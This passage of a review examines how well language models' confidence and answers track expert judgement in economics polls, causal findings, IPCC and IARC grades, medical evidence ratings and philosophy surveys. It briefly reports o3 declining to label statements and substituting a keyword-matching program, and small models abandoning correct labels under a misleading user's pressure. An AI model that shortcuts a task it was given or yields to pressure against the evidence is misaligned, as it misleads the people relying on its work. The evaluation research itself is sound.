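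The results depend on how the economists' ratings are converted to percentages. With five possible answers, a 1 could reasonably mean 20%, the chance of matching by a random pick, and a 10 could mean 100%, with the other ratings evenly spaced between them. The economists' mean confidence would then be 62%, and their mean overconfidence would nearly double, from 0.054 to 0.101. The average model's overconfidence would rise from 0.170 to 0.198. Models would still be more overconfident on average, but about twice as overconfident as the economists rather than three times.

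Scoring answers against the modal answer affects the economists' row too. Their 52.4% reflects how much the panelists agreed with one another, not how much they know. The scoring also helps explain why the economists' match rate peaks at moderate confidence and falls at the highest ratings. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the surest panelists tend to hold minority views, and Gordon and Dahl did find that more confident panelists were slightly more likely to reject the consensus. But a very confident economist is presumably also more likely to answer "strongly agree", which counts as a miss whenever the modal answer is "agree".

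In the study, all 15 models were also less likely to match an economist's vote the more confident the economist was, by an average of 1.85 percentage points per point of confidence. This could be because models that almost never answer "strongly agree" can hardly ever match the economists who do.

The Brier scores are poor. Only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. Each of the 15 models, and the economists as a group, would have scored better by stating their own overall match rate every time. They could not have known that rate in advance, but the comparison shows that the variation in their confidence added too little information to make up for its errors.

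Some models barely varied their confidence. Gürdal and Torul measured the spread of ratings by their entropy in bits, which would be 3.32 if all ten ratings were equally common. The economists' ratings had an entropy of 3.17, while Claude 3 Haiku's had an entropy of 1.07, about the same as using two ratings equally often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's confidence differed most between matches and misses, but it was only 0.57 points higher on average for matches.

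### What happens when the economists disagree?

A model's confidence should fall when the evidence is thin, and heavy disagreement among experts is often a sign of that. Gürdal and Torul regressed each model's confidence on the standard deviation of the economists' votes. All five flagship models (one newer model from each company) were less confident on questions that divided the economists. The drop was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a coefficient of −0.25, while Grok 4.1's was only −0.07. If one question has a standard deviation half a scale point higher than another, Claude's confidence would be about 1.25 points out of 10 lower on that question, and Grok's about 0.35 points lower.

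These coefficients don't capture every way of expressing doubt, because a model can also vote "uncertain" and be confident in that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 voted "uncertain" more often when the economists disagreed more, while Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku almost never did, however divided the panel was.

For some models, stated confidence was most informative on the hardest questions. On the most divided third of the propositions, an extra point of confidence went with a match rate about 16 percentage points higher for Grok 4, 12 for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made practically no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Grok 4's confidence was too high overall, but it was still useful for predicting which of its answers would match.

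The models' errors, measured as distance from the modal answer, also grew as the economists disagreed more. The models did somewhat worse on recent polls, but this trend was weak, at 0.007 scale points a year, and it shrank by about three quarters once the researchers controlled for how much the economists disagreed and how many voted "uncertain". Each extra 10 percentage points of "uncertain" votes went with about 0.08 scale points more error. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than on recent ones as such.

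The conclusion is plausible, but the scoring would produce some of this pattern by itself, since a few votes can decide the modal answer on a divided question. The regression that includes the measures of disagreement also explains only about 9% of the variation in error.

### Do the models remember the polls?

The Clark Center publishes its results, so a model may recall them. Even if its training data doesn't include the votes, it may include articles in which the same economists explain their views. Gürdal and Torul looked for signs of recall at the training cutoff, because a model that relies on it should show a jump in error on propositions published just after that date.

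This test covers only two older models, because newer ones had too few polls after their cutoffs to compare. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.213 scale points at the cutoff (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku's changed by −0.053, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.664).

This is weak evidence for recall in one model. With two tests, a p-value of 0.028 would narrowly miss a standard correction for multiple testing. A jump would also not show what the model had recalled, because the training data lack later news and research as well as later poll results. The researchers acknowledge that the Claude result does not rule out recall either. For the other 13 models, recall remains possible on every proposition that predates their training cutoff.

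### Published findings as the answer key

Scoring models against published research avoids the problem of divided votes. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, a cause (such as a higher subsidy) and an outcome (such as the take-up of insurance). The model must say whether the study reported an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. Language models extracted and filtered the findings. Three economics professors checked 206 of them and approved 87% of those that had passed the filter.

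Across 19 models, the best scores on the basic task were about 84% in economics and 83% in finance. Proprietary models averaged about 73% and open ones about 60%, while a simple classifier that used only the words in the question scored about 47%. When a study had found no significant effect, models answered correctly only 19% of the time on average across the tasks. This resembles the shortage of "uncertain" answers in the panel data, although a null result is not the same as ambiguous evidence.

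Models also leaned too heavily on related research. In a second task, Lee and colleagues showed them a similar study's finding before asking about the target study. When the two studies had different results, accuracy was 44%, compared with 56% without the extra study. Economists make the same kind of judgement when deciding whether evidence from one country applies to another.

EconCausal compares models with only three economists, who answered ten questions per task. On the basic task, the economists scored 36% in economics and 70% in finance, while proprietary models scored 56% and 92% on the same questions. When a related study pointed to the wrong answer, the economists scored 47% and the models 36%. Thirty answers per task are too few to establish either difference, and nobody matched the questions to the economists' specialties. The same three people had earlier checked the dataset,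 and two of them co-wrote the paper. Lee and colleagues present the results only as a rough reference, so the results can't replace an expert panel.

The evidence on confidence is also thin. It covers one model, GPT-4o, and uses the probabilities the model assigned to the four possible answers instead of its stated confidence. Lee and colleagues report an ECE of 0.839 on finance findings with no significant effect, but selecting questions by their correct answer can give even a well-calibrated model a high ECE. Suppose a model says "increase" with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If we keep only the questions where the correct answer was "no effect", all of those answers are wrong and the ECE is 0.8. The low accuracy on null results is better evidence of a weakness.

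GPT-4o also rarely abstained. When the researchers removed the description of the setting and added an "unknown" option, the model chose it on 7% of economics questions and 9% of finance questions. The economists on the Clark Center's panels declined to vote about twice as often, even though they were given the full proposition.

EconCausal's checks for recall were more extensive than the test at the training cutoff. Lee and colleagues asked the models to identify the paper behind a question. Proprietary models got the title, an author and the journal right 23% of the time, and open models less than 1%. Models that could name the paper were not consistently more likely to answer correctly. On the second task, the proprietary models' average accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower on papers issued after August 2025, while the open models' was 1.0 point higher. Recall therefore doesn't seem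 to explain most of the models' success on these questions, although a model could still have absorbed a finding without being able to name its source.

### Do the models favor one school of economics?

Economists have long distinguished "freshwater" departments such as Chicago, which have a reputation for favoring free markets, from "saltwater" ones such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, which have one for being friendlier to regulation. Gürdal and Torul tested whether the models' votes matched one group more than the other on the same proposition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists in neither group, and saltwater economists 1.9 points more often. GPT-5.2 showed no difference between the two groups. The freshwater figure was higher for ten of the 15 models.

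Gürdal and Torul call this a freshwater bias, but the evidence for it is mixed. In several models the two schools differ by less than the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures, for example, were 1.6 and 1.3 points, each with a standard error above half a point. Gürdal and Torul also analyzed the models' written reasons and found a lean in the opposite direction. A department may also be a poor guide to its members' views, because Gordon and Dahl found that panelists from the same university were no more likely than others to vote alike.

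The models also matched Nobel laureates more often than other panelists, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training data give extra weight to the best-known economists. Abstentions could partly explain both this result and the one for schools. The analysis uses all 45,983 responses, which seem to include about 8,200 from economists who did not vote. If those count as mismatches, any group that abstains less will seem closer to the models. If a model matches about half of the votes cast, a group that abstained four percentage points less often would gain about two points, which is as large as most of the reported effects.

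*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied policy preferences without using a panel. GPT-4o-mini played a government minister or central banker and scored proposed policies from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). The 640 scenarios covered five kinds of policy and every combination of good and bad forecasts for seven outcomes, and the model scored each scenario 100 times. A bad forecast for unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points. Bad forecasts for inequality and environmental harm each lowered it by about 14, financial instability by 13, public debt by 9 and inflation by 7. A forecast of higher growth raised it by only 3. Four other models rated the fiscal stimulus scenarios, and unemployment had the largest effect on the scores of all four.

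Chupilkin describes these priorities as left of center, but the weights depend on the size of the changes in the scenarios. Even in the "low growth" version, growth was half a percentage point above the baseline forecast. There is also no correct answer to how much inflation is worth tolerating for lower unemployment. No economists scored the same scenarios, so the study shows what the models weighed most heavily under these prompts, but not whether economists would have weighed it differently.

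Published findings allow a more direct test. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,056 EconCausal findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Four language models judged what each side would expect, without using the actual result, and two economics professors accepted nearly all the classifications they checked. The actual result matched one side's expectation in 878 cases.

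Models did worse on the contested questions, with proprietary ones averaging 61% on them and 75% on the rest. The answer key here doesn't depend on anyone's vote, so this gap supports Gürdal and Torul's conclusion that scoring alone doesn't explain why contested questions are hard for models.

Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published result was the one interventionists would expect. The average accuracy gap was 8.5 percentage points for proprietary models and 14.2 for open ones. It was largest in healthcare, at 20 points, and close to zero in trade. When Lee and colleagues matched the questions for difficulty, the overall gap was 9.5 points. The gap also persisted under five alternative prompts.

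A model could show such a gap without any ideology beyond what it had learned from the literature. Interventionists were right in 57.7% of the 878 cases. Suppose a model knew half of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the interventionist result 57.7% of the time. It would be about 8 points more accurate on interventionist findings than on the others, close to the gap for proprietary models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of published results may contribute to the gap, and that this mix may reflect which studies get done and published.

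Models also lean in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the free-market side was right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this fits its tilt toward freshwater economists in the panel data. GPT-5.2 favored neither school in the panel data, but here it was 10 points more accurate when the interventionist side was right.

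## Can models tell how confident climate and cancer assessors are?

Climate and cancer assessors publish one agreed grade, not individual votes as the Clark Center does. Researchers have tested whether models can guess that grade when it is hidden. On climate statements, models without web access do only modestly better than simple baselines. With web search, one model got nearly 90% right, but it probably found the answers in the reports.

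### How the grades work

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for this step, but say that confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement and "should not be interpreted probabilistically". On the separate likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

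Authors don't all apply these rules in the same way. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists working on IPCC reports. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only about 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% of the experts would not have assigned a confidence level. A model's wrong answer about a label may therefore reflect how a particular team applied the guidance rather than an error about the science.

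IARC's working groups grade three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies in animals, and research on biological mechanisms. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two decisions from 2025. IARC put gasoline in Group 1 ("carcinogenic") because there was sufficient evidence that it causes bladder cancer and a form of leukaemia in adults. It put human cytomegalovirus, a common infection, in Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic"). Studies had linked the virus to a childhood leukaemia but could not rule out chance or other causes.

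The groups do not represent levels of probability. According to IARC's *Preamble* (2019), "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, and Group 3 ("not classifiable") is not a finding of safety. It often means that the necessary research is missing. According to BBEMG, IARC also had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", until 2019, and an archived IARC list shows only one agent in it.

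### Guessing the IPCC's labels

In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each ending with a confidence label in parentheses. They removed the labels from 300 of these sentences and asked three models to supply them. They told the models that climate scientists had graded each statement, then asked, "What is their confidence level?"

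Answering a ClimateX question means reporting the consensus rather than the model's own credence, and the two can differ widely. For example, the IPCC gives, with high confidence, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Someone who accepts this finding might put the probability that the true value lies in the range at 70%. The right answer to the ClimateX question would still be "high", because the label describes how strong the basis for the estimate is.

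The models also gave no confidence ratings for their guesses. They could indicate uncertainty only by answering "I don't know", which they did for at most 4% of the statements in any confidence class. They were able to withhold a label, though. When given grammatical nonsense, GPT-3.5 did so 57% of the time and GPT-4 25%.

GPT-4 did best, with 47.0% correct when the prompt included four labelled examples and 44.3% without them. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2%. The test set has 50 "low", 100 "medium", 100 "high" and 50 "very high" statements, so always answering "medium" would score 33%, only about three percentage points below the volunteers' score. Lacombe and colleagues did not test climate scientists, so how well an expert would score is unknown.

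The models distinguished the labels better in the physical science volume, which was published before GPT-3.5's training cutoff, than in the two later volumes on impacts and mitigation. Lacombe and colleagues coded the four confidence levels from 0 to 3 and measured how steeply a model's average guess rose with the real label. A perfect guesser would have a slope of 1 and a random one a slope of 0. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's slope fell from 0.435 on the earlier volume to 0.189 on the later ones, and GPT-4's fell from 0.445 to 0.297.

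Lacombe and colleagues think this gap strongly suggests recall. They also point out that the volumes cover different subjects, some of which may be better represented in the training data. Kause and colleagues' survey suggests another explanation, that physical scientists may follow the guidance more consistently, which should make their labels easier to predict.

### Do the models overstate expert confidence?

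Lacombe and colleagues report that all three models overestimated confidence on low- and medium-confidence statements. On a scale from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high"), GPT-4's guesses for "low" statements averaged 1.06 when it was given examples, about one level too high. Its guesses for "very high" statements averaged 1.98, about one level too low. Anyone unsure of the answers will show this pattern, because wrong guesses can only be too high for "low" statements and too low for "very high" ones.

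The average over all 300 statements is a better test. GPT-4's guesses were 0.10 levels too high on average, compared with 0.19 for the volunteers. The third model, Cohere's Command XL, overestimated the experts' confidence by much more, about 0.7 levels.

GPT-4 answered "low" only about six times, and was right five times. It may have used the label rarely because the IPCC does. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, and such statements are rarer in the full dataset than in the test set. A model that has learned how rarely the IPCC uses "low" will miss many of the low-confidence statements in a test set that includes extra ones.

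Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave the same 300 statements to newer models. The table combines results from both papers. "Overestimate" is the average guess minus the average label, in levels.

| | Accuracy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always "medium" | 33.3% | −0.50 |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% | +0.19 |
| Word-matching program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% | +0.17 |
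| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| GPT-4 with four examples (2023) | 47.0% | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Small classifier trained on ClimateX | 53.7% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |

Most of the other models overestimated by 0.2 to 0.4 levels on average. If a typical guess is off by about one level, the standard error of an average over 300 statements is about 0.06, so the overestimate is not just chance. It is modest, though, and the most accurate model showed almost none.

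The accuracy figures are less precise. For a score near 45%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got five more statements right than GPT-4 had with examples two years earlier, which is well within the margin of error. Lacombe and colleagues describe the progress since early 2023 as marked, but they compare Gemini with GPT-3.5's 39.7%.

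The classifier's five-point lead over Gemini isn't conclusive either. The researchers trained the classifier, a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters, on the other 7,794 statements, so its training included thousands of IPCC labels, in proportions adjusted to match the test. IPCC reports also repeat their main findings in summaries, so some training sentences may nearly duplicate test sentences.

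A statement's wording can reveal much about its label. When the researchers gave o3 all 300 statements at once, it declined to label them and eventually wrote a short program that assigned, for example, "high" to sentences containing "very likely" and "medium" to those containing "suggest". The program scored 40.7%, within about one standard error of GPT-4o's score. A model could get much of its score from such cues without knowing how strong the evidence is.

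### Does longer reasoning make the guesses worse?

The 2025 paper by Lacombe and colleagues argues that longer reasoning harms performance. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, reason for up to 24,576 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. Without reasoning, it labelled 125 of the 300 statements correctly, or 41.7%. It reached 135 with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 107 with 768, and returned to 125 with the maximum, so longer reasoning did not consistently reduce accuracy.

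The differences in between may be due to chance. If the researchers had tested each budget on a fresh set of 300 statements, the gap between two scores would have a standard error of about 4 points. The early gain of 3.3 points is smaller than that, and the 6-point fall from no reasoning to the low point is 1.5 standard errors. The fall from the peak to the low point is 9.3 points, or 2.3 standard errors, but this compares the best of several budgets with the worst. With ten equally good budgets, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 9 points between the best and worst scores.

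However, all the budgets used the same statements, which removes some of the noise. The fewer answers that changed between right and wrong, the more noise this removes. The net loss of 18 correct answers at 768 tokens would be 2.3 standard errors if 60 answers changed, but 1.6 if 120 did. The dip may be real, but these figures don't establish it.

The cancer results are stronger evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy. Lacombe and colleagues compiled a list of 1,053 agents classified by IARC and asked the same model for each agent's group. Accuracy was 66.9% without reasoning, 62.4% once the model began to reason, and 62.2% at the maximum reasoning budget. If the test used all 1,053 agents, the drop is slightly more than two standard errors, even if we ignore that the questions were the same each time.

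The higher scores don't show that the model had more knowledge of cancer than of climate. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026) lists 498 of 1,060 agents in Group 3, so a model that always answered "Group 3" would score about 47%. The classifications are also public, and a model may reproduce an agent's group from its training data without any knowledge of the studies behind it.

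Reasoning also pushed the model's guesses upward. On the climate statements, its overestimate grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. If these are percentages of the average label, 1.5, the overestimate grew from 0.09 to 0.32 levels. That increase is about three standard errors and is the best-supported effect of reasoning in the paper.

On the IARC list, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens, but this is harder to interpret. Nearly half of the agents are in Group 3, which is scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 3, so any wrong guess about them is too high. Any loss of accuracy will therefore tend to raise the average guess. The scale also treats "not classifiable" as the lowest level of confidence, although the label often reflects missing research.

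The reasoning results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering, yet it had the highest accuracy of any language model tested without search or extra training, and one of the smallest overestimates. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's: a few hundred tokens of reasoning made Flash guess higher labels, and reasoning probably made it less accurate on IARC's groups.

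### What did web search find?

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models had been limited more by access to evidence than by reasoning ability. But the test sentences come from reports that are free online and print the label after each sentence, so a model that finds the sentence can copy its label. The 2023 prompt named these reports as the source of the statements, and the 2025 paper describes no step to keep them out of the search results.

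The high score is a reason to suspect copying. To score this high by weighing the evidence independently, a model would have to reach the same judgement as the IPCC's authors nine times out of ten, and Kause and colleagues' survey suggests that the authors themselves would not always agree. The remaining errors don't rule out copying, because the researchers had reworded some statements for clarity, which could make them harder to find.

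A better test would give the model the evidence but not the label. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested 19 fairly small open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which grades confidence in a similar way. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim with progressively more text, starting with a description of the evidence, then adding a list of research gaps, and finally the assessors' account of their confidence, which reveals the label.

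Their study also measures confidence as well as answers, using the probabilities that the network assigns to the four labels. Koneru and colleagues score these with the ranked probability score, where lower is better:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} (P_k - O_k)^2$$

The labels are ordered from "low" to "very high". $P_k$ is the total probability the model gives to the lowest $k$ labels, and $O_k$ is 1 if the correct label is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct label is "high" and a model gives it 0.6. If the other 0.4 is on "very high", the score is 0.16. If it is on "low", the score is 0.32, because "low" is further from the correct label.

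Adding evidence generally improved both accuracy and this score when the prompt was neutral. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B got 52.9% right, Qwen2.5-7B 50.5% and a Llama-3 model 31.8%, all below the 53.9% that always answering "high" would have scored.

Koneru and colleagues also tested the models with a simulated user who argued for a wrong label. When the user said that leading climate scientists supported that label, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the claim alone fell to 4.3%. Including the description of the evidence raised it to 38.1%, adding the research gaps left it at 35.8%, and the authors' account of their confidence brought it to 58.6%. The model therefore often gave the wrong answer under pressure even when it was shown the correct label. These figures can't be compared directly with the search result, since the models were much smaller and the user was misleading them. But the method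 separates the effect of evidence from the effect of seeing the answer.

The next IPCC assessment will make a cleaner test possible. The IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of its physical science volume to expert review from August to October 2026. Once the final volume is out, researchers could show its statements, with the confidence labels removed, to models that were trained before its release and have no web access. Those models could not have memorized the published labels.

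### Grades of medical evidence

The closest medical counterpart to the IPCC's confidence levels is GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Even trained reviewers don't always give the same rating. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* compared one reviewer's GRADE ratings with those of three colleagues. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.5 to 1.0.

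Researchers have tested models on one factor in such ratings, the risk that flaws in a clinical trial have biased its result. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement with published ratings from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. More recently, *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reported a kappa of 0.78 between GPT-5's overall ratings and those of human reviewers, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and o3-mini.

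That is a large improvement, but the score also depends on which humans the model is compared with. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3 with a new panel of reviewers and with the original reviewers. The model's median kappa was 0.33 with the panel but 0.14 with the original reviewers. The two human groups reached only 0.28 with each other. The model therefore agreed with the panel about as well as the original reviewers did, but it agreed with the original reviewers only half as well as the panel did.

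Cancer research has the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them gave the same answer to 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions, or 92%. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because on a question with three options, at least two of three people guessing at random would match 78% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The study counted a model as performing at expert level if adding its answers to the experts' did not significantly lower the group's agreement. This test is easier to pass when the experts agree less with one another.

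These comparisons cover the grades but not the models' confidence in them. How readily a model draws a conclusion gives some indication of its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gives models summaries of the studies behind a Cochrane review and asks for the review's conclusion. The five possible answers include "Insufficient Data" and "Uncertain Effect", so the test can show when a model reports a clear effect but the reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to support one.

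## Do models show less disagreement than experts do?

In most studies that have checked, models disagree less than experts do. Whether that is a fault depends on what the researchers asked for. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on uniformity in models' output, points out that training that makes answers more accurate also makes them more alike, so a narrower range of answers is not a problem in itself but becomes harmful when people stop encountering other views.

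Take a profession that splits like the 40 economists in the earlier example, with 10% strongly agreeing, 40% agreeing, 30% uncertain and 20% disagreeing. Two members drawn at random give the same answer with probability

$$0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.30$$

If two models correctly estimate how the profession splits and each gives the most common answer as its single best answer, they will agree every time, and neither will have made a mistake. But if a researcher asks one model to answer as each of the 40 economists in turn and it answers "agree" 40 times, it has failed to reproduce the panel's disagreement. A model that is asked for the vote shares and puts everything on "agree" makes the same error.

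### Models that each give their own answer

The economics study belongs to the first case, since each model answered every proposition once. Gürdal and Torul compared the answers of all 105 pairs of models, and of 3,419 pairs of economists who had both answered at least 100 of the same propositions. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, and two economists did so 39.1% of the time.

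The models answer "agree" so often that about half of this gap could arise even if the answers were unrelated to the questions. Two models drawing answers at random from the models' overall mix would match about 44% of the time, compared with about 28% for two economists drawing from the mix of votes cast.

Gürdal and Torul argue that easy questions don't fully explain the models' agreement. On the third of propositions that divided economists least, models agreed with each other 79.6% of the time and economists did so 46.5% of the time. On the most contested third, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. The ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.0, although the gap shrank slightly, from 33 to 30 percentage points. The researchers consider it implausible that models would converge on a single correct answer to a contested question. But the published evidence can still support one answer to such a question best,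 and models trained on much the same evidence should often pick it.

But the models do seem to share something beyond knowledge of the panel's views. On average, they matched the panel's most common answer 58% of the time and one another 69% of the time. Two models can't both give the panel's most common answer more often than either one does alone. So in at least 11% of comparisons, two models agreed on a different answer. In some of these cases, the panel must have strongly agreed with a proposition while the models only agreed. Others may come from shared training text, or from the models' answers reflecting the evidence better than the panel's did.

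Whatever the cause, a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the models made errors independently. Choosing the second model from a different company barely helps, since models from the same company agreed 70.8% of the time and models from different companies agreed 69.2% of the time. Gürdal and Torul conclude that a group of models from several companies is less diverse than a human panel, which seems right at least for models given the same prompt and run once.

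The models' written reasons may vary more than their votes. Agreement between models was 72% on propositions from 2011–2018 and only slightly lower, at 66%, on those from 2024–2026, while their explanations appeared to spread out much further. The evidence on explanations comes from two-dimensional maps of the texts' meaning, which can distort distances.

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a similar pattern in philosophy. David Freeborn, a philosopher there, gave a range of frontier models the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers about 100 questions in their field. The models often agreed with one another where philosophers are divided, or as he puts it, they "compress the disagreement space". This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also differed from the philosophers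 on some questions, for instance by favoring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure. The models' agreement isn't in itself an error, but someone who asks three models a disputed question and gets the same answer from each could easily mistake this for a consensus among philosophers.

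### Ratings with less spread

*How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026), a study by staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measured the spread of ratings across the items rated instead of across the raters. Several OpenAI models rated more than 500 of the IMF's regular reports on its members' economies, using a scale of 1 to 4 for how well each report covered the links between the financial system and the wider economy. Economists had answered the same questionnaire.

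The models' ratings were higher on average than the economists' and less spread out. GPT-4o's ratings were heavily skewed toward the top of the scale. Ratings from o1 and GPT-5 clustered in the upper middle, with far fewer low ratings than the economists gave. GPT-4.1's distribution was the closest to the economists'.

Less spread in the models' ratings could be appropriate, because an economist's rating partly reflects how strict that economist is, and a good estimate of a report's quality would exclude this. But differences in strictness should mostly average out over many reports, so they can't easily explain why the models' ratings also differed less between groups of countries. The economists rated reports on emerging markets 0.49 points lower than those on advanced economies, and reports on low-income countries 0.77 points lower. For GPT-5, the differences were 0.19 and 0.41.

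Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the economists may have graded each report relative to the others, whereas the models received one report at a time. If so, the models may have used the scale differently without being worse judges. They also suggest that the models may have given credit for mentioning a topic without assessing how well the report handled it.

In the study, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On yes-or-no questions about the 2024 reports, o1 matched the economists 81% of the time, with average confidence of about 81%. GPT-4.1 matched them 76% of the time, with confidence of about 86%, and GPT-5 81% of the time, with confidence of about 88%. If the economists' answers count as correct, GPT-4.1 was overconfident by about 10 percentage points and GPT-5 by about 7, while o1's confidence was about right. On open-ended questions, the models matched the economists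 less often, but their confidence was only slightly lower.

### Models that answer as individual philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026) tested the second case in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers who had posted answers to the PhilPapers questions on a public directory. In each prompt, they described one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialties and interests, and asked the model to answer as that person. They scored the answers from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept") in steps of 0.25.

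The table shows the average variance of the answers to a question, and the strongest correlation between any part of a philosopher's background and any view. One of the seven models is a version of Llama that the researchers trained further.

| | Variance per question | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in the sample | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
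| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. The gap looks smaller on the original scale because variance squares the distances. The philosophers' standard deviation was about 0.25, or one step on that scale, and the models' ranged from 0.16 to 0.21. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most varied model, showed no variation on 10 of the 100 questions.

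The models ran at temperature 0, which makes their apparent failure to reproduce the philosophers' disagreement hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of philosophers accept a view and 40% reject it, regardless of background. A model that always answers "accept" will be right 60% of the time. A model that answers "accept" for a random 60% of them reproduces the split, but it will be right about individuals only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer for each profile, so only differences between the profiles can produce variation. It could therefore answer "accept" every time even if its probabilities matched the 60/40 split.

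Shi and Haupt chose this temperature to separate the models' knowledge from random variation, and they leave other temperatures to future work. Their variance figures therefore show that this way of simulating philosophers produces too little disagreement, but not that the models incorrectly estimate how divided philosophers are.

The human figures are also limited, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. Each human variance is therefore based on about 53 people, and the other 81% of answers may not be missing at random. Shi and Haupt think it plausible that people skipped questions they had not considered deeply, whatever their views. But people with firm views may also be more likely to post them, which would make philosophers look more divided than they are. Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers were missing too, and not necessarily for the same people.

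### Do the models stereotype specialists?

The models exaggerated how far a philosopher's specialty predicts their views, which is stronger evidence of a fault. In the full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation Shi and Haupt report between background and a view is 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in that view. The strongest in their own sample is 0.57, but the small number of answers probably inflated it. The strongest correlations in the models' answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

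GPT-5.1's figure of 0.93 was for the link between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, roughly the view that a person is a living organism and persists as one. The full survey reports no significant link between the two. In the models' answers, specialists in logic also tended strongly toward logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models rely on associations between words, and both pairs fit that explanation well.

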